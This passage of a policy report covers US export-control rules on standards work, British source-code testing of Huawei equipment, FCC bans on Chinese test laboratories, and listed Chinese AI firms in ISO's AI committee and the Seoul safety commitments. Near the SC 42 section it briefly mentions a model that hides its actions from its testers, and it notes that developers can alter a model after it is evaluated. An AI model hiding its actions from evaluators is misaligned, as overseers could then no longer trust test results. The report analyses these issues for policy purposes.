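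Her result would change if the four companies let anyone join. BIS told commenters in 2024 that material can count as published even if it is available only for a fee or to members, provided that any interested member of the public could join by paying the dues. A standard that anyone can buy therefore counts as published, even if its owner enforces the copyright.

### Aircraft, certificates and plugfests

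Civil aviation was the clearest case for the 2024 changes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets worldwide standards for aircraft. Both the US Federal Aviation Administration and its Russian counterpart take part. Many Russian organisations are under US controls that go beyond the Entity List, so the 2022 exemption did not allow Americans to talk freely there. The exemption's wording also required that compliance with a standard not be mandatory, but governments write ICAO standards into national law. BIS removed that wording and extended the exemption to every kind of restricted end user. It cited air safety and the interests of American manufacturers. If the United States stayed away, it argued, foreign actors would set the standards and might disregard American interests or even "actively work to destabilize them".

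In comments described in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Align Standards-Setting Rules With Fundamental Research Controls* (2024), Boeing called the remaining end-user controls an "impediment" and said the new rule would help it and other American firms work on ICAO's standards for aircraft noise and carbon emissions.

Conformity assessment raised a different difficulty, because most product testing happens after a standard is published. The 2022 wording used the future tense and could be read as excluding that testing. The 2024 text covers activity for standards that are already published. BIS also confirmed that the tester need not belong to the body that wrote the standard, so an independent certification authority qualifies.

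BIS left one point unclear. Asked to mention conformity assessment in the definition of "published", it replied that no change was needed because its definition of standards work already covered such exchanges if they served "the purpose of standards-development activities". That sounds narrower than the regulation, which covers applying a standard as well as developing one. The regulation is the binding text, and a laboratory that tests a finished phone is applying a standard, so it is probably safe, though cautious lawyers also consider BIS's replies.

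The hardest case was the plugfest, where competitors test whether their products work together. One commenter explained that telecom and computing standards often leave out details that products need to work together, so engineers have to find the gaps by connecting the products. Vendors usually do this before a product goes on sale, and often before they have announced it, so the events are confidential and vendors may even be anonymous to each other. When two products fail to connect, the companies share only what they need to find the fault.

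The commenter asked BIS to cover this work. BIS agreed with "most of these comments", which also dealt with several other subjects, but its explanation of the new text did not mention plugfests. A plugfest for a published standard appears to be exempt under that text if the information is in a permitted class, because vendors are implementing the standard and nothing in section 734.10 requires them to make their fault reports public. This is an inference from the wording, and BIS has not confirmed it.

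The exemption in section 734.10 covers only technology and software, but a plugfest also involves devices, such as prototype phones. An American vendor may tell a Huawei engineer why their two products failed to connect. If she leaves him her prototype so that he can investigate, however, she has transferred a physical item to a listed company, and the exemption does not cover that transfer.

### What BIS did not grant

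Several commenters asked BIS to extend the exemption to the general business of standards organisations, such as exchanging information on industry trends and emerging issues, but BIS did not. Someone who tells other members about a newly found vulnerability is therefore covered if she is helping to repair or apply a published standard, but may not be if she is only passing on a warning. This leaves much of the security complaint unresolved, although BIS had quoted it sympathetically.

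In the first round, another commenter asked BIS to add standardised benchmarks to its definition of a standard, meaning software that an industry group develops to measure a computer's speed or energy use. BIS agreed that software should be covered but did not add benchmarks. Software released to develop or apply a standard can qualify. Whether a benchmark can itself be a standard depends on whether it is a "document or other writing", and BIS has not settled that question.

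BIS also did not change which sensitive technologies the exemption covers. In 2020, fourteen commenters had asked it to go beyond EAR99 and anti-terrorism items, some as far as chips and source code, but BIS added only the cryptographic entries. Export controls on artificial intelligence came up in both rounds with little result. One commenter in 2020 proposed exempting AI companies by name, and in 2022 BIS asked the public whether the exemption was broad enough for fields including energy, biotechnology and AI. Its replies in 2024 dealt with aviation and information technology.

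### The cost of staying away

BIS defends the exemption by arguing that national security is at greater risk if Americans stay out of standards groups than if they take part and some low-level technology reaches listed organisations. Without Americans, a group will still write its standard, perhaps around the products of Chinese companies, and American manufacturers will have to redesign their own products or lose sales. BIS made this argument in 2022 and strengthened it in 2024, writing that the risk of staying out "far outweighs" the risk of taking part.

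The argument depends on the standard going ahead without the Americans. One commenter told BIS that if China adopted its own benchmark, Chinese manufacturers and the Chinese government would specify all the testing details, putting American companies at a disadvantage in the Chinese market. Another pointed out that a company shut out of a standards body never agrees to its patent rules, so it can charge what it likes for any of its inventions that the standard needs. On this view, American firms are safer if Huawei takes part.

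BIS's other premise is that the leakage is small, and its reasoning here is less careful. It described EAR99 and anti-terrorism items as "already widely available on the global market". That may be true of most products in those classes, but a classification reflects how sensitive a kind of technology is, not how many people have it. The engineer's test results are EAR99, and nobody outside her company has seen them. In its 2022 announcement, BIS also claimed that the publication requirement "undermines any risk of unwanted transfer of proprietary technology". The requirement can't do that, because it applies to the finished standard and not to what people disclose while developing it.

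A hawk could also argue that the exemption is hard to reconcile with the listing. In 2019 BIS required a licence to send Huawei even EAR99 technology, with a presumption of denial. If that decision was right, it is not obvious why the same technology is harmless in a working group, where engineers explain how things work to people who can ask questions. Exporters also need not report these releases, so BIS has no routine way to learn how much technology passes through the exemption. No commenter seems to have made this argument to BIS. All 22 comments in the first round were broadly supportive, and the nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule, as BIS summarised them, asked for a wider or clearer exemption.

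The published criticism is that the exemption is too narrow. The Technology Trade Regulation Alliance, a trade group, argued in 2024 that BIS should treat standards work as another form of publication, whatever the class of technology. An American may present unclassified technology at a conference open to the public without first determining its export classification, and a university scientist may do the same with fundamental research. Only standards work requires that step, and the alliance said the requirement still had a "chilling effect". It doubted that BIS had a clear legal basis for the limit, and compared standards work to other commercial speech that the First Amendment protects. If BIS kept the limit, the alliance wanted it to extend the exemption to more entries in electronics, computing and telecommunications, where it thought standards groups might already be discussing controlled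 items.

The alliance is right about the burden. An engineer can't classify a remark in the middle of an argument, and companies that are unsure will tell her to keep quiet. The comparison with a public conference is less convincing, because everyone at a conference hears the technology at the same moment, including the speaker's allies and customers, while a listed company in a closed working group may learn something that the public never will. BIS rejected the broader reading in 2022 for a similar reason, writing that technology released in standards work is not necessarily published. The publication requirement doesn't limit what people release, so the class limit is the main legal protection in the exemption. Removing it would leave little protection besides companies' wish to keep their secrets.

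For telecoms, that wish matters a great deal. A company has no reason to share more with Huawei than winning the argument requires, and BIS already lets ordinary Chinese firms receive the classes in the exemption. BIS's conclusion is therefore reasonable for telecoms, although BIS gives no measurement of either risk. The conclusion also depends on the technology under discussion being mostly low-level, as telecom commenters assured BIS that theirs was. The balance of risks might be different for a standard that requires sharing more sensitive material.

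The industry welcomed the 2024 rule. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which had restricted Huawei's participation in 2019, said the rule confirmed that its members' standards work "is not restricted by the Export Administration Regulations". The Aerospace Industries Association was confident that the change would not impede American participation. These statements show that the lawyers were relieved. Only attendance and contribution records could show whether American engineers then began to speak more freely, and none of the commenters produced such figures.

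### Still an interim rule

BIS has amended the exemption since July 2024 but has not finalised it. The first change, a week later, was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations; Corrections* (2024), which only repaired Entity List wording that BIS had altered by mistake. In October 2024 BIS added the spacecraft software and technology in the fourth class. Thompson Hine's *BIS, DDTC Publish a Series of Rules* (2024), a law firm's summary, attributes the addition to the same wish to keep Americans in international standards work. These items, like the cryptographic entries, are more sensitive than EAR99 items, so BIS has now twice added controlled technology to the exemption when it wanted Americans in a particular field of standards.

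There is no sign of a final rule. BIS's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 contained more than 20 new rulemakings, but none of those highlighted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) concern standards. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) covers BIS's main actions up to the end of June 2026 and reports no change to the exemption. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) lists four BIS rules under White House review on 19 July 2026, none of them on standards.

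The 2024 interim final rule has full legal force, so companies can rely on it now, but BIS could narrow or withdraw the standards exemption without advance notice. BIS issued this rule that way, because the export control statute exempts such rules from the usual requirement to consult first. In August 2019 it removed the 5G standards paragraph from Huawei's temporary licence after three months, far less time than it takes to write an ISO standard.

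## Security testing of Huawei equipment

The US exemption for standards work covers testing a product against a published standard, so an American company may discuss a test method with Huawei without a licence. But no government has to believe the result when Huawei, or a laboratory it owns, runs the test. The British government tried to solve that problem by having people it trusted read Huawei's source code.

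### The laboratory in Banbury

In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. The centre examined Huawei equipment that British phone and broadband companies had installed or were about to install. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget, but GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of its senior managers. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved each year's list of products to test.

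The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) covers the centre's work in 2019. The centre had 39 staff at the end of that year. All of them needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort during vetting, which took about six months. Staff could inspect Huawei's source code, hardware and finished software. In 2019 they examined 42 products individually and made four larger studies of how operators had combined Huawei products in real networks, including early 5G radio equipment.

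When testers at the Huawei-owned laboratory found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If the flaw was of national significance, they could withhold the details from Huawei until British operators had dealt with it, as they did in 2019.

The government set up an oversight board in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and BT and Vodafone had seats alongside officials. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if members disagreed. Each year it reported to the National Security Adviser, who sent copies to the National Security Council and a summary to Parliament's intelligence committee. All members agreed the 2020 report, so Huawei's executives on the board accepted its criticism of the company's engineering.

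The board also hired the accountants Ernst & Young each year to check that Huawei's headquarters was not steering the centre. For 2019 they found no major concerns. They also found that Huawei had been late in fulfilling five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests, and that Huawei had received three reports on minor flaws before the NCSC or the operators did. These lapses are small, and finding them is decent evidence that the auditors were actually checking. The audit did not cover the quality of the testing, which the NCSC reviewed itself.

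The centre's independence was limited. Its managing director could spend money and hire people only under a letter of authority from Huawei. That letter lapsed in December 2020, and Huawei later issued a new one. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) adds that a contractual matter had in practice restricted the NCSC's choice of products to test that year. The board objected and reported that Huawei understood its position.

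### What the testers found

The centre's published findings are mostly about software defects. The NCSC thought these came from poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. They still matter for security because any attacker can exploit a careless mistake.

Huawei's programmers often ignored the company's own rules for writing secure code. In 2018 the NCSC concluded that some developers might be hiding bad practice rather than fixing it. Some programming functions are easy to misuse, and the testers found code that redefined the safe versions to behave like the unsafe ones. A search for the unsafe names would have missed this code.

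In 2019 the testers found critical flaws in equipment for home broadband lines, in the software that handles messages from customers. British operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "extraordinary action" to limit the risk. Huawei repaired the flaws on time, but in doing so added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections. The NCSC told Huawei to rewrite the code completely, and Huawei rewrote much of it.

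Huawei also used another company's old operating system, which was due to lose mainstream support in 2020. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards in British networks. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and a further 23% reached the end of their supported lives. The HCSEC Oversight Board praised this progress during a pandemic but reported no overall improvement in software quality over the year.

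Each year the board had to state how confident it was that Britain could manage the long-term risk of using Huawei. In its reports on 2018 and 2019 it offered only "limited assurance", and even that depended on the testing. The NCSC reasoned that it could direct repairs in an emergency because the centre's work had given people in Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects.

These findings are good evidence about Huawei's software, but they do not show that it was worse than its competitors', because nobody has published a comparable inspection of Ericsson's or Nokia's code. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Britain may have been able to examine Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's.

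### Matching the code to the product

Inspecting source code is useful only if the manufacturer built the shipped product from that code. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that runs on the equipment. To check for a match, the testers compile the source code they inspected and compare the result with the binary the operators received. If the two are the same, or the testers can explain every difference, they have shown "binary equivalence".

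Verification took years. The centre first tried in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the parts of the code that covered features British operators had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised the full code and the means to build it, and it appears to have provided the full code since 2017. The centre had verified one product by the time of the board's report on 2018, and it verified eight product builds in 2019.

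Huawei then committed to binary equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last because Huawei was matching code to products as a special project for Britain. The NCSC wanted the match to result automatically from how Huawei built all its software.

Differences between versions made testing harder. In 2019 the four British mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station. Huawei said that all five came from one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so it could not use other countries' analysis of Huawei products, which might have covered versions that Britain did not have.

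AI testers face the same difficulty, because a developer can change a model after a test by training it further or by altering the instructions and filters around it. A laboratory that reports a score therefore also has to show that the public is using the model it tested.

### How a US chip rule changed the British decision

The 2019 listing of Huawei also covered its British subsidiary, and therefore the centre. The testers had trouble obtaining some tools and equipment but kept to their schedule that year. Huawei began to replace American components in its products, and the NCSC at first thought the centre could cope with the changes. In January 2020 the NCSC advised operators that they could still use Huawei equipment within limits, under a risk plan that relied on the centre.

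NCSC later explained why the listing had done so little damage. Huawei had stockpiled components and concluded that many of the parts it needed were below the EAR's usual 25% threshold for US content. Its subsidiary HiSilicon could also design substitutes for American chips, and outside factories could make them without a new export because they already had the American technology they used.

On 15 May 2020 the US government closed this route by amending its foreign-produced direct product rule. Under the amendment, a factory anywhere in the world needed a US licence to deliver a chip to Huawei if Huawei had been involved in its design and the factory's equipment was the product of controlled US technology, however little US technology the chip contained. A second restriction covered items that Huawei had produced or developed using controlled US technology or software. Since American tools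 are common throughout the chip industry, the NCSC saw no way for a supplier to provide Huawei-designed chips lawfully without a licence, and it did not expect the US government to grant one.

The amendment caused two problems for Britain, the first of them legal. The centre belonged to a listed company, so sending it a Huawei product, or the designs and binaries its testers needed, could now break US law. The NCSC read the rule as stopping a British government programme from inspecting Chinese equipment for security flaws. That can't have been the purpose, since the US announcement was about Huawei's chip production.

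The second problem was technical and more serious. Huawei would have to redesign its products without the chips it had built them around. It could use ordinary processors from other companies, but fitting a new processor into an old design is risky, and the centre's reports had given the NCSC little confidence in Huawei's engineers. Washington could also tighten the rule again to block those processors. The other option was to make chips without American tools, which the NCSC called a "truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. If Huawei managed it quickly, the testers would have to assess equipment made with tools that no outsider had examined. The NCSC thought gaining confidence in such equipment might be impossible.

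On 14 July 2020 the British government announced that operators could not buy new Huawei equipment for 5G after 31 December, and that they had to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie said the decision followed the NCSC's new advice on the US sanctions. Operators also had to stop buying Huawei equipment for fibre broadband, but later. Another law firm, Freshfields, expected this to happen within two years, according to its note *UK bans Huawei starting with 5G and Europe may follow*. The NCSC wanted the delay because only one other established company was supplying this equipment in Britain.

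The order to remove equipment went further than the NCSC's analysis. The agency's risk plan had still covered 5G equipment already in use, and the agency warned that quickly removing Huawei equipment from all British networks would be more dangerous than leaving it in.

The July 2020 decision came after doubts arose about whether the NCSC could test Huawei's future products. Huawei's poor software doesn't explain the timing, because the board had already withheld full assurance for 2018 and the NCSC still accepted Huawei in part of the network in January 2020. Britain had been willing to use equipment with known defects, but not equipment that its testers might be unable to assess.

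The published documents do not rule out the possibility that Washington wanted its allies to drop Huawei and that the chip rule gave British ministers a technical reason to agree. The NCSC wrote that the United States would probably keep changing its measures until they worked, which is partly a judgement about politics. The oversight board, which knew the test results best, had no input into the decision.

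The legal problem was easier to fix. On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the Entity List. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this the only way to keep the centre running. The controls on the centre's independence did not change, but Huawei remained its indirect parent. The suspended Affiliates Rule would extend listings to subsidiaries. If it took effect, a similar move might not be enough for a future joint test of AI models that needed a laboratory inside a listed Chinese company.

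### A test that every manufacturer can take

Few countries could copy the Banbury centre, and few manufacturers would want to open one in every country where they sell. GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, worked with 3GPP on a cheaper scheme, the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which GSMA runs. 3GPP's members write security requirements for each type of network equipment and a test for each requirement, and 3GPP publishes them like its other specifications.

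In the first step of NESAS, auditors examine how a manufacturer designs, builds and updates its products, including how it controls changes to its code and handles reports of flaws. An accredited laboratory then runs the 3GPP tests on a particular product. It might check for network connections that the product leaves open unnecessarily, or send the product malformed messages to see whether it crashes. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, and can show the report to any operator considering a purchase.

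Huawei announced in 2020 that its 5G base station and core network equipment had passed the 3GPP tests. This can be consistent with the findings from Banbury, because the 3GPP tests mostly examine how a product behaves, while the British testers read its source code. A product can respond correctly to every test message and still contain careless code that leads to later flaws.

The pass does not seem to have changed British or American policy. Britain kept its ban, and a pass could not have addressed the NCSC's main concern, which was about products that Huawei had yet to redesign. The United States has kept adding restrictions. In June 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned imports of more equipment from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers, according to *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), a Reuters report in the Express Tribune.

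NESAS is still useful to an operator in a country that allows Huawei, because the operator can read one report instead of paying for its own tests. Huawei, its competitors and their customers agreed on what to test and how, but none of them could commit a government to act on the results.

### The FCC's "bad labs"

In the United States, the dispute moved from Huawei's equipment to the laboratories that test devices from all manufacturers. The FCC regulates devices that emit radio waves, such as phones, laptops and baby monitors. Before selling one, a company usually has to send it to a laboratory, which measures the emissions and writes a report. The tests mainly check that the device won't interfere with other radio signals or expose its owner to too much radiation. A certification body then reviews the report and decides whether to approve the device.

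The laboratories have to meet the international standard ISO 17025, and the certification bodies have to meet ISO 17065. Both set requirements for competence, consistency and impartiality. A laboratory in Shenzhen and one in Texas can therefore hold the same accreditation and take the same measurements.

The FCC went further in May 2025. Its *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) bars any laboratory or certifier, anywhere in the world, if a "prohibited entity" controls it or owns at least 10% of it. Prohibited entities include everyone on the BIS Entity List and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, as well as governments that the Commerce Department has named as foreign adversaries, including China's.

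FCC chairman Brendan Carr said that trusting "a lab like Huawei" to keep out prohibited equipment did not sound like "a smart bet", Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Votes to Block Foreign-Controlled 'Bad Labs'* reported. The FCC now treats a BIS listing as a reason to distrust an organisation's measurements, although BIS does not base listings on whether an organisation measures radio signals correctly.

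Under the standards exemption, an American company can probably discuss a test with a listed laboratory, but the FCC rule means the agency will not accept the laboratory's report. The company would also still need a BIS licence to send the laboratory the product.

The FCC (2026) reported that by 30 April 2026 it had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories. *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), an FCC order adopted the same day, gives 21. The order counts only laboratories that the FCC had stopped recognising, which probably explains the difference. In October, Reuters reported "several dozen" without giving a source. Around the time of the 2025 rule, the risk-data company Kharon put the number of accredited Chinese laboratories and certifiers at about 175, so the first rule removed a minority of them.

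Ownership was not the FCC's only ground for acting against Chinese test laboratories. Telecompaper's *FCC bars Chinese test lab from delivering US certification testing* describes a laboratory in Dongguan that faced removal after FCC investigators obtained an admission about its own submissions. That would be a reason to distrust a laboratory in any country.

The 2026 extension is much larger. The April order sped up approval of some new technologies for companies that use laboratories in the United States or in countries with a reciprocal testing agreement. On 29 October the FCC voted to stop recognising laboratories and certifiers in countries, including China, that deny equal treatment to American laboratories. The ban will take effect in December 2028. More than a hundred Chinese laboratories could lose recognition, according to *美国投票禁止中国实验室认证输美电子产品* (2026), from the Chinese business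 news site Caixin.

The Express Tribune quotes Carr as saying that 82% of electronics were tested in China in 2025, and about 4% in the United States. He argued that laboratories see confidential product details months before release, and could steal designs or let insecure equipment through. The FCC added in its April order that it can compel an American laboratory to answer questions, whereas some foreign companies had avoided accountability by using the rules on serving legal papers abroad.

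The Chinese objection is about trade. *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who expect the ban to raise costs and disrupt supply chains in the United States as well. They are probably right about costs, at least at first, because the remaining laboratories would have to do several times as much work as they do now. The two-year delay suggests that the FCC also expects costs to rise at first.

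Under the 2025 rule, a laboratory that belongs to a listed company stays excluded until that company leaves the list or sells its stake in the laboratory, even if the laboratory's testing improves. Under the 2026 rule, the Chinese government could restore recognition for many private laboratories by signing an agreement that gives American laboratories equal treatment.

### Agreeing on a test and accepting a result

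Neither government objects to the radio tests themselves. A Chinese laboratory can run the measurements that the FCC requires, under an international standard for laboratories, and the FCC publishes the reports once it approves a device. From December 2028, however, the FCC will stop accepting reports from Chinese laboratories. Two countries can therefore agree on how to run a test while one still rejects all of the other's results.

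Governments normally deal with this through a separate treaty called a mutual recognition agreement. According to the FCC, some of these agreements commit each country to accept test reports from the other's recognised laboratories on terms no less favourable than it gives its own. The United States has none with China that covers these tests. Engineers in a standards body can write the technical standard that laboratories follow, but only governments can sign an agreement on whose test results their regulators will accept.

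The same problem could affect a joint AI safety standard. Even if experts from both countries agreed on how to test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, and laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco both ran the test properly, American officials would still have to decide whether to rely on the Beijing result. If a listed organisation had produced it, they might well reason as the FCC did.

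Britain's experience shows what a country can need before it accepts test results about a rival's product. Britain relied on testers it had vetted, who had access to the source code, a way to match that code to the shipped product, and the power to choose what to examine. Huawei agreed to all this for the sake of its British sales. Matching the code for eight product builds still took until about nine years after the centre opened, and a rule written in a third country then undermined the arrangement within two months.

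A sceptical government can sometimes repeat a test instead of trusting the other side's laboratory. The FCC already requires certifiers to retest samples of products they have approved, and anyone can buy a phone and measure its emissions. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can also be retested. An American laboratory that doubts a Chinese report on such a model can run the agreed tests itself, although it might miss weaknesses in the safeguards that the developer adds to its own service. If the developer keeps its model private, outside testers need its permission to repeat any test, and a foreign government has little evidence besides the report.

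## Listed Chinese AI organisations in standards and safety bodies

In October 2019, five months after it listed Huawei, BIS listed three of China's best-known AI companies: the face recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii, and the speech recognition firm iFlytek. BIS accused them of helping the Chinese state surveil and repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In 2025 BIS listed two organisations that had taken part in international AI safety work: the model developer Zhipu in January, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March.

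Huawei kept its seat in 3GPP after its listing but lost much of the informal contact with Americans that went with it. The listed AI organisations meet Americans in a formal standards committee, where the US exemption for standards work now protects low-level exchanges, and through looser company pledges and scientific dialogues, which the exemption mostly does not cover.

### Seats in SC 42

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired it since then, and his term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation that represents the United States in ISO, holds the secretariat, which manages the committee's work.

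The members of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, are countries rather than companies. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 individual experts. An American engineer who wants to join goes through ANSI, which began recruiting with *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A Chinese engineer goes through China's national standards administration, whose domestic mirror committee is also numbered SC 42. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state research institute, runs the mirror committee.

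More than 100 experts from the Chinese committee are registered in SC 42, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards work for Europe's standards bodies. SESEC says these experts have led six published international documents and are leading five more. A CESI vice-president led a Chinese delegation of 29 to the parent committee's November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, where SESEC counts more than 100 delegates in all, including Americans and Russians.

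The committee's September 2025 business plan lists an American as convenor of the working group on data and a Chinese expert as convenor of the one on computing methods. SESEC's report three months later lists China as convenor of both, so either the data group's convenor had changed or SESEC was mistaken. A US listing of a Chinese company does not affect China's vote, because the vote belongs to the country and not to any company that BIS can list.

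SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek all take part in the Chinese side of this system. Weeks after the listing, Biometric Update's *SenseTime to lead Chinese working group setting facial biometrics standards* reported that SenseTime was leading a national group on face recognition, whose members included iFlytek and the camera maker Dahua, which was also newly listed. SenseTime and iFlytek then joined the new mirror committee (EqualOcean, *SenseTime, Along with Huawei and Tencent, Joins the 'AI Committee'*). They also have experts on a separate 41-member national committee (South China Morning Post, *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent executives among Big Tech members*).

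The *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 edition)* (2021), a Chinese document translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes Megvii and the listed camera maker Hikvision in the same list of organisations as IBM's Chinese subsidiary. So two years after the listings, at least one American company's subsidiary was still publicly associated with a Chinese standards project alongside listed firms.

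It is harder to establish which of these companies' employees sit in SC 42 itself, because the business plan identifies officers by national body, not employer. Some of the hundred Chinese experts very probably work for listed companies. At a Beijing symposium on international AI standards in April 2026, Huawei reported on progress in SC 42 to an audience that included SenseTime and iFlytek, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). Americans in a working group often can't tell which members work for listed companies, because ISO does not require delegates to name an employer.

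For almost three years this uncertainty carried a legal risk. Until September 2022 the exemption for standards work covered only Huawei, so it did not protect an American who explained an unpublished test method to a SenseTime engineer in an SC 42 working group. The argument that 3GPP's papers were public the moment it received them had reassured its members, but it did not fit SC 42, which keeps its working documents behind a user account. Since September 2022 the exemption has covered low-level technology that people release to any of these companies for a standard that ISO will publish. ISO's standards qualify even though it charges for them, since anyone can buy them.

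The committee's business plan reports that membership has grown every year, by about 15% in the latest, and Americans still hold the chair and the secretariat. This is decent evidence that the listings did not drive the US or China out. It doesn't show whether Americans spoke less freely between 2019 and 2022, which was the problem at 3GPP.

### What SC 42 has written about testing

SC 42 develops its documents on testing AI in a joint group with ISO's software engineering committee, under two British convenors. The first published part of the main series, 42119, appeared in November 2025 as a technical specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. The abstract from ISO (2025) describes it as guidance on applying ISO's existing software-testing standards to AI. Testers start from the risks of a particular system and of how its makers build and maintain it, then choose test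 methods to suit those risks.

Another part covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. ISO (2026) lists formal methods (mathematical proof), simulation and evaluation as the approaches in the 2026 final draft. A further part, which entered the work programme in April 2025, covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO (2025) gives its scope as "technology-agnostic guidance", including common terms, ways to identify risks and lines of attack, and methods for planning and running an assessment.

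These documents would help with part of a joint safety standard. If laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco both used the red-teaming guide, each could describe what it had attacked and how in terms the other would recognise. But guidance written for any technology is unlikely to contain the biology tasks, hacking exercises or number of attempts that a frontier evaluation needs, and even less likely to specify the score at which a model becomes dangerous. The document whose title comes closest to the fear of losing control of AI is a 2024 specification on the "controllability" of automated systems, one of the six that Chinese experts led. It covers how an operator takes control of such a system, which is a narrower problem than a model that hides its actions from its testers.

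The committee's schedule is also slow for this subject. In the business plan, the testing group expects to finish an introduction to the series and a document on testing machine-learning systems within about three years, and one on systems that keep learning after release in more than five. The computing group lists a "potential AGI related topic" for the same period. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Developers release new frontier models several times a year, so any test that SC 42 specified in detail could be out of date before its final ballot.

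An SC 42 proposal on testing and evaluation could help frontier methods reach the committee sooner. The version published by BSI, Britain's national standards body, refers to the joint tests that an international network of government AI safety institutes ran in November 2024 and February 2025, and to the open-source testing tools Inspect and Moonshot. China does not belong to that network. If SC 42 wrote the institutes' methods into a specification, Chinese experts could comment and vote on them, and American experts could discuss them with colleagues from listed companies under the standards exemption, as long as the technology stayed within the exempt classes.

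Chinese experts also lead SC 42's draft on the risks of generative AI. This looks like the best available example of a joint safety document, but SESEC's account of the December 2025 meeting in Beijing makes it less encouraging. Drafters from Alibaba Cloud, who also contribute to the international text, proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They borrowed the international framework, but one said that its technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China and that the changes would be substantial. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national version before ISO finished, to gain a first-mover advantage.

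China had already done something similar with a standard for judging how well organisations manage AI risk. It took the description of the risk management process from an ISO document and added its own scoring system. According to SESEC, the main sources of risk in the standard are discrimination, biased data, breaches of privacy, deepfakes and "information cocoons" (feeds that show people only what they already like). These harms are real, but very different from the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen.

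The Chinese national standard for testing large models came out on 29 December 2025. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop it, so no American company took part. Export controls may have had little to do with that, since national standards in many countries often have no foreign contributors. A CESI official told the December meeting that China was moving to a "closed-loop" system, in which Chinese organisations develop the chips, the models and the methods for testing them. He presented this as a move away from dependence on foreign suppliers, and US export controls are an obvious reason to want that.

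SC 42 therefore meets the first two conditions for a joint safety standard fairly well, since its members can lawfully exchange low-level technology and both countries attend. Its weak point is whether the standards get used, because a Chinese expert can lead an international document in good faith while colleagues at home write a different one that Chinese companies will follow instead.

### Zhipu and the Seoul commitments

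Zhipu is a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and develops the GLM family of language models. In May 2024 it signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, which included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft.

The commitments are voluntary. Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its most capable models, to define thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Each also promised to have internal and external testers attack its models to find weaknesses, and to work towards sharing information. The companies were to publish safety frameworks setting out these measures by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

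BIS listed Zhipu on 16 January 2025, less than four weeks before that summit. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) contains ten entries for the company and its affiliates in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. BIS said it listed all ten because they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Anyone sending them an item subject to the EAR needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

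That reason is vague. The legal test for a listing requires specific facts, but the published rule does not set them out, so an outsider can't tell whether Zhipu had worked for the army or had only done research that the army could use. The same rule is more specific about an unrelated company, which it lists for helping to develop lithography, the process that prints circuits on chips, for advanced Chinese factories. "Advanced artificial intelligence research" describes what every leading Chinese model developer does, so a company deciding whether to work with another of them can't use the Zhipu entry to judge the risk that BIS will list that developer too.

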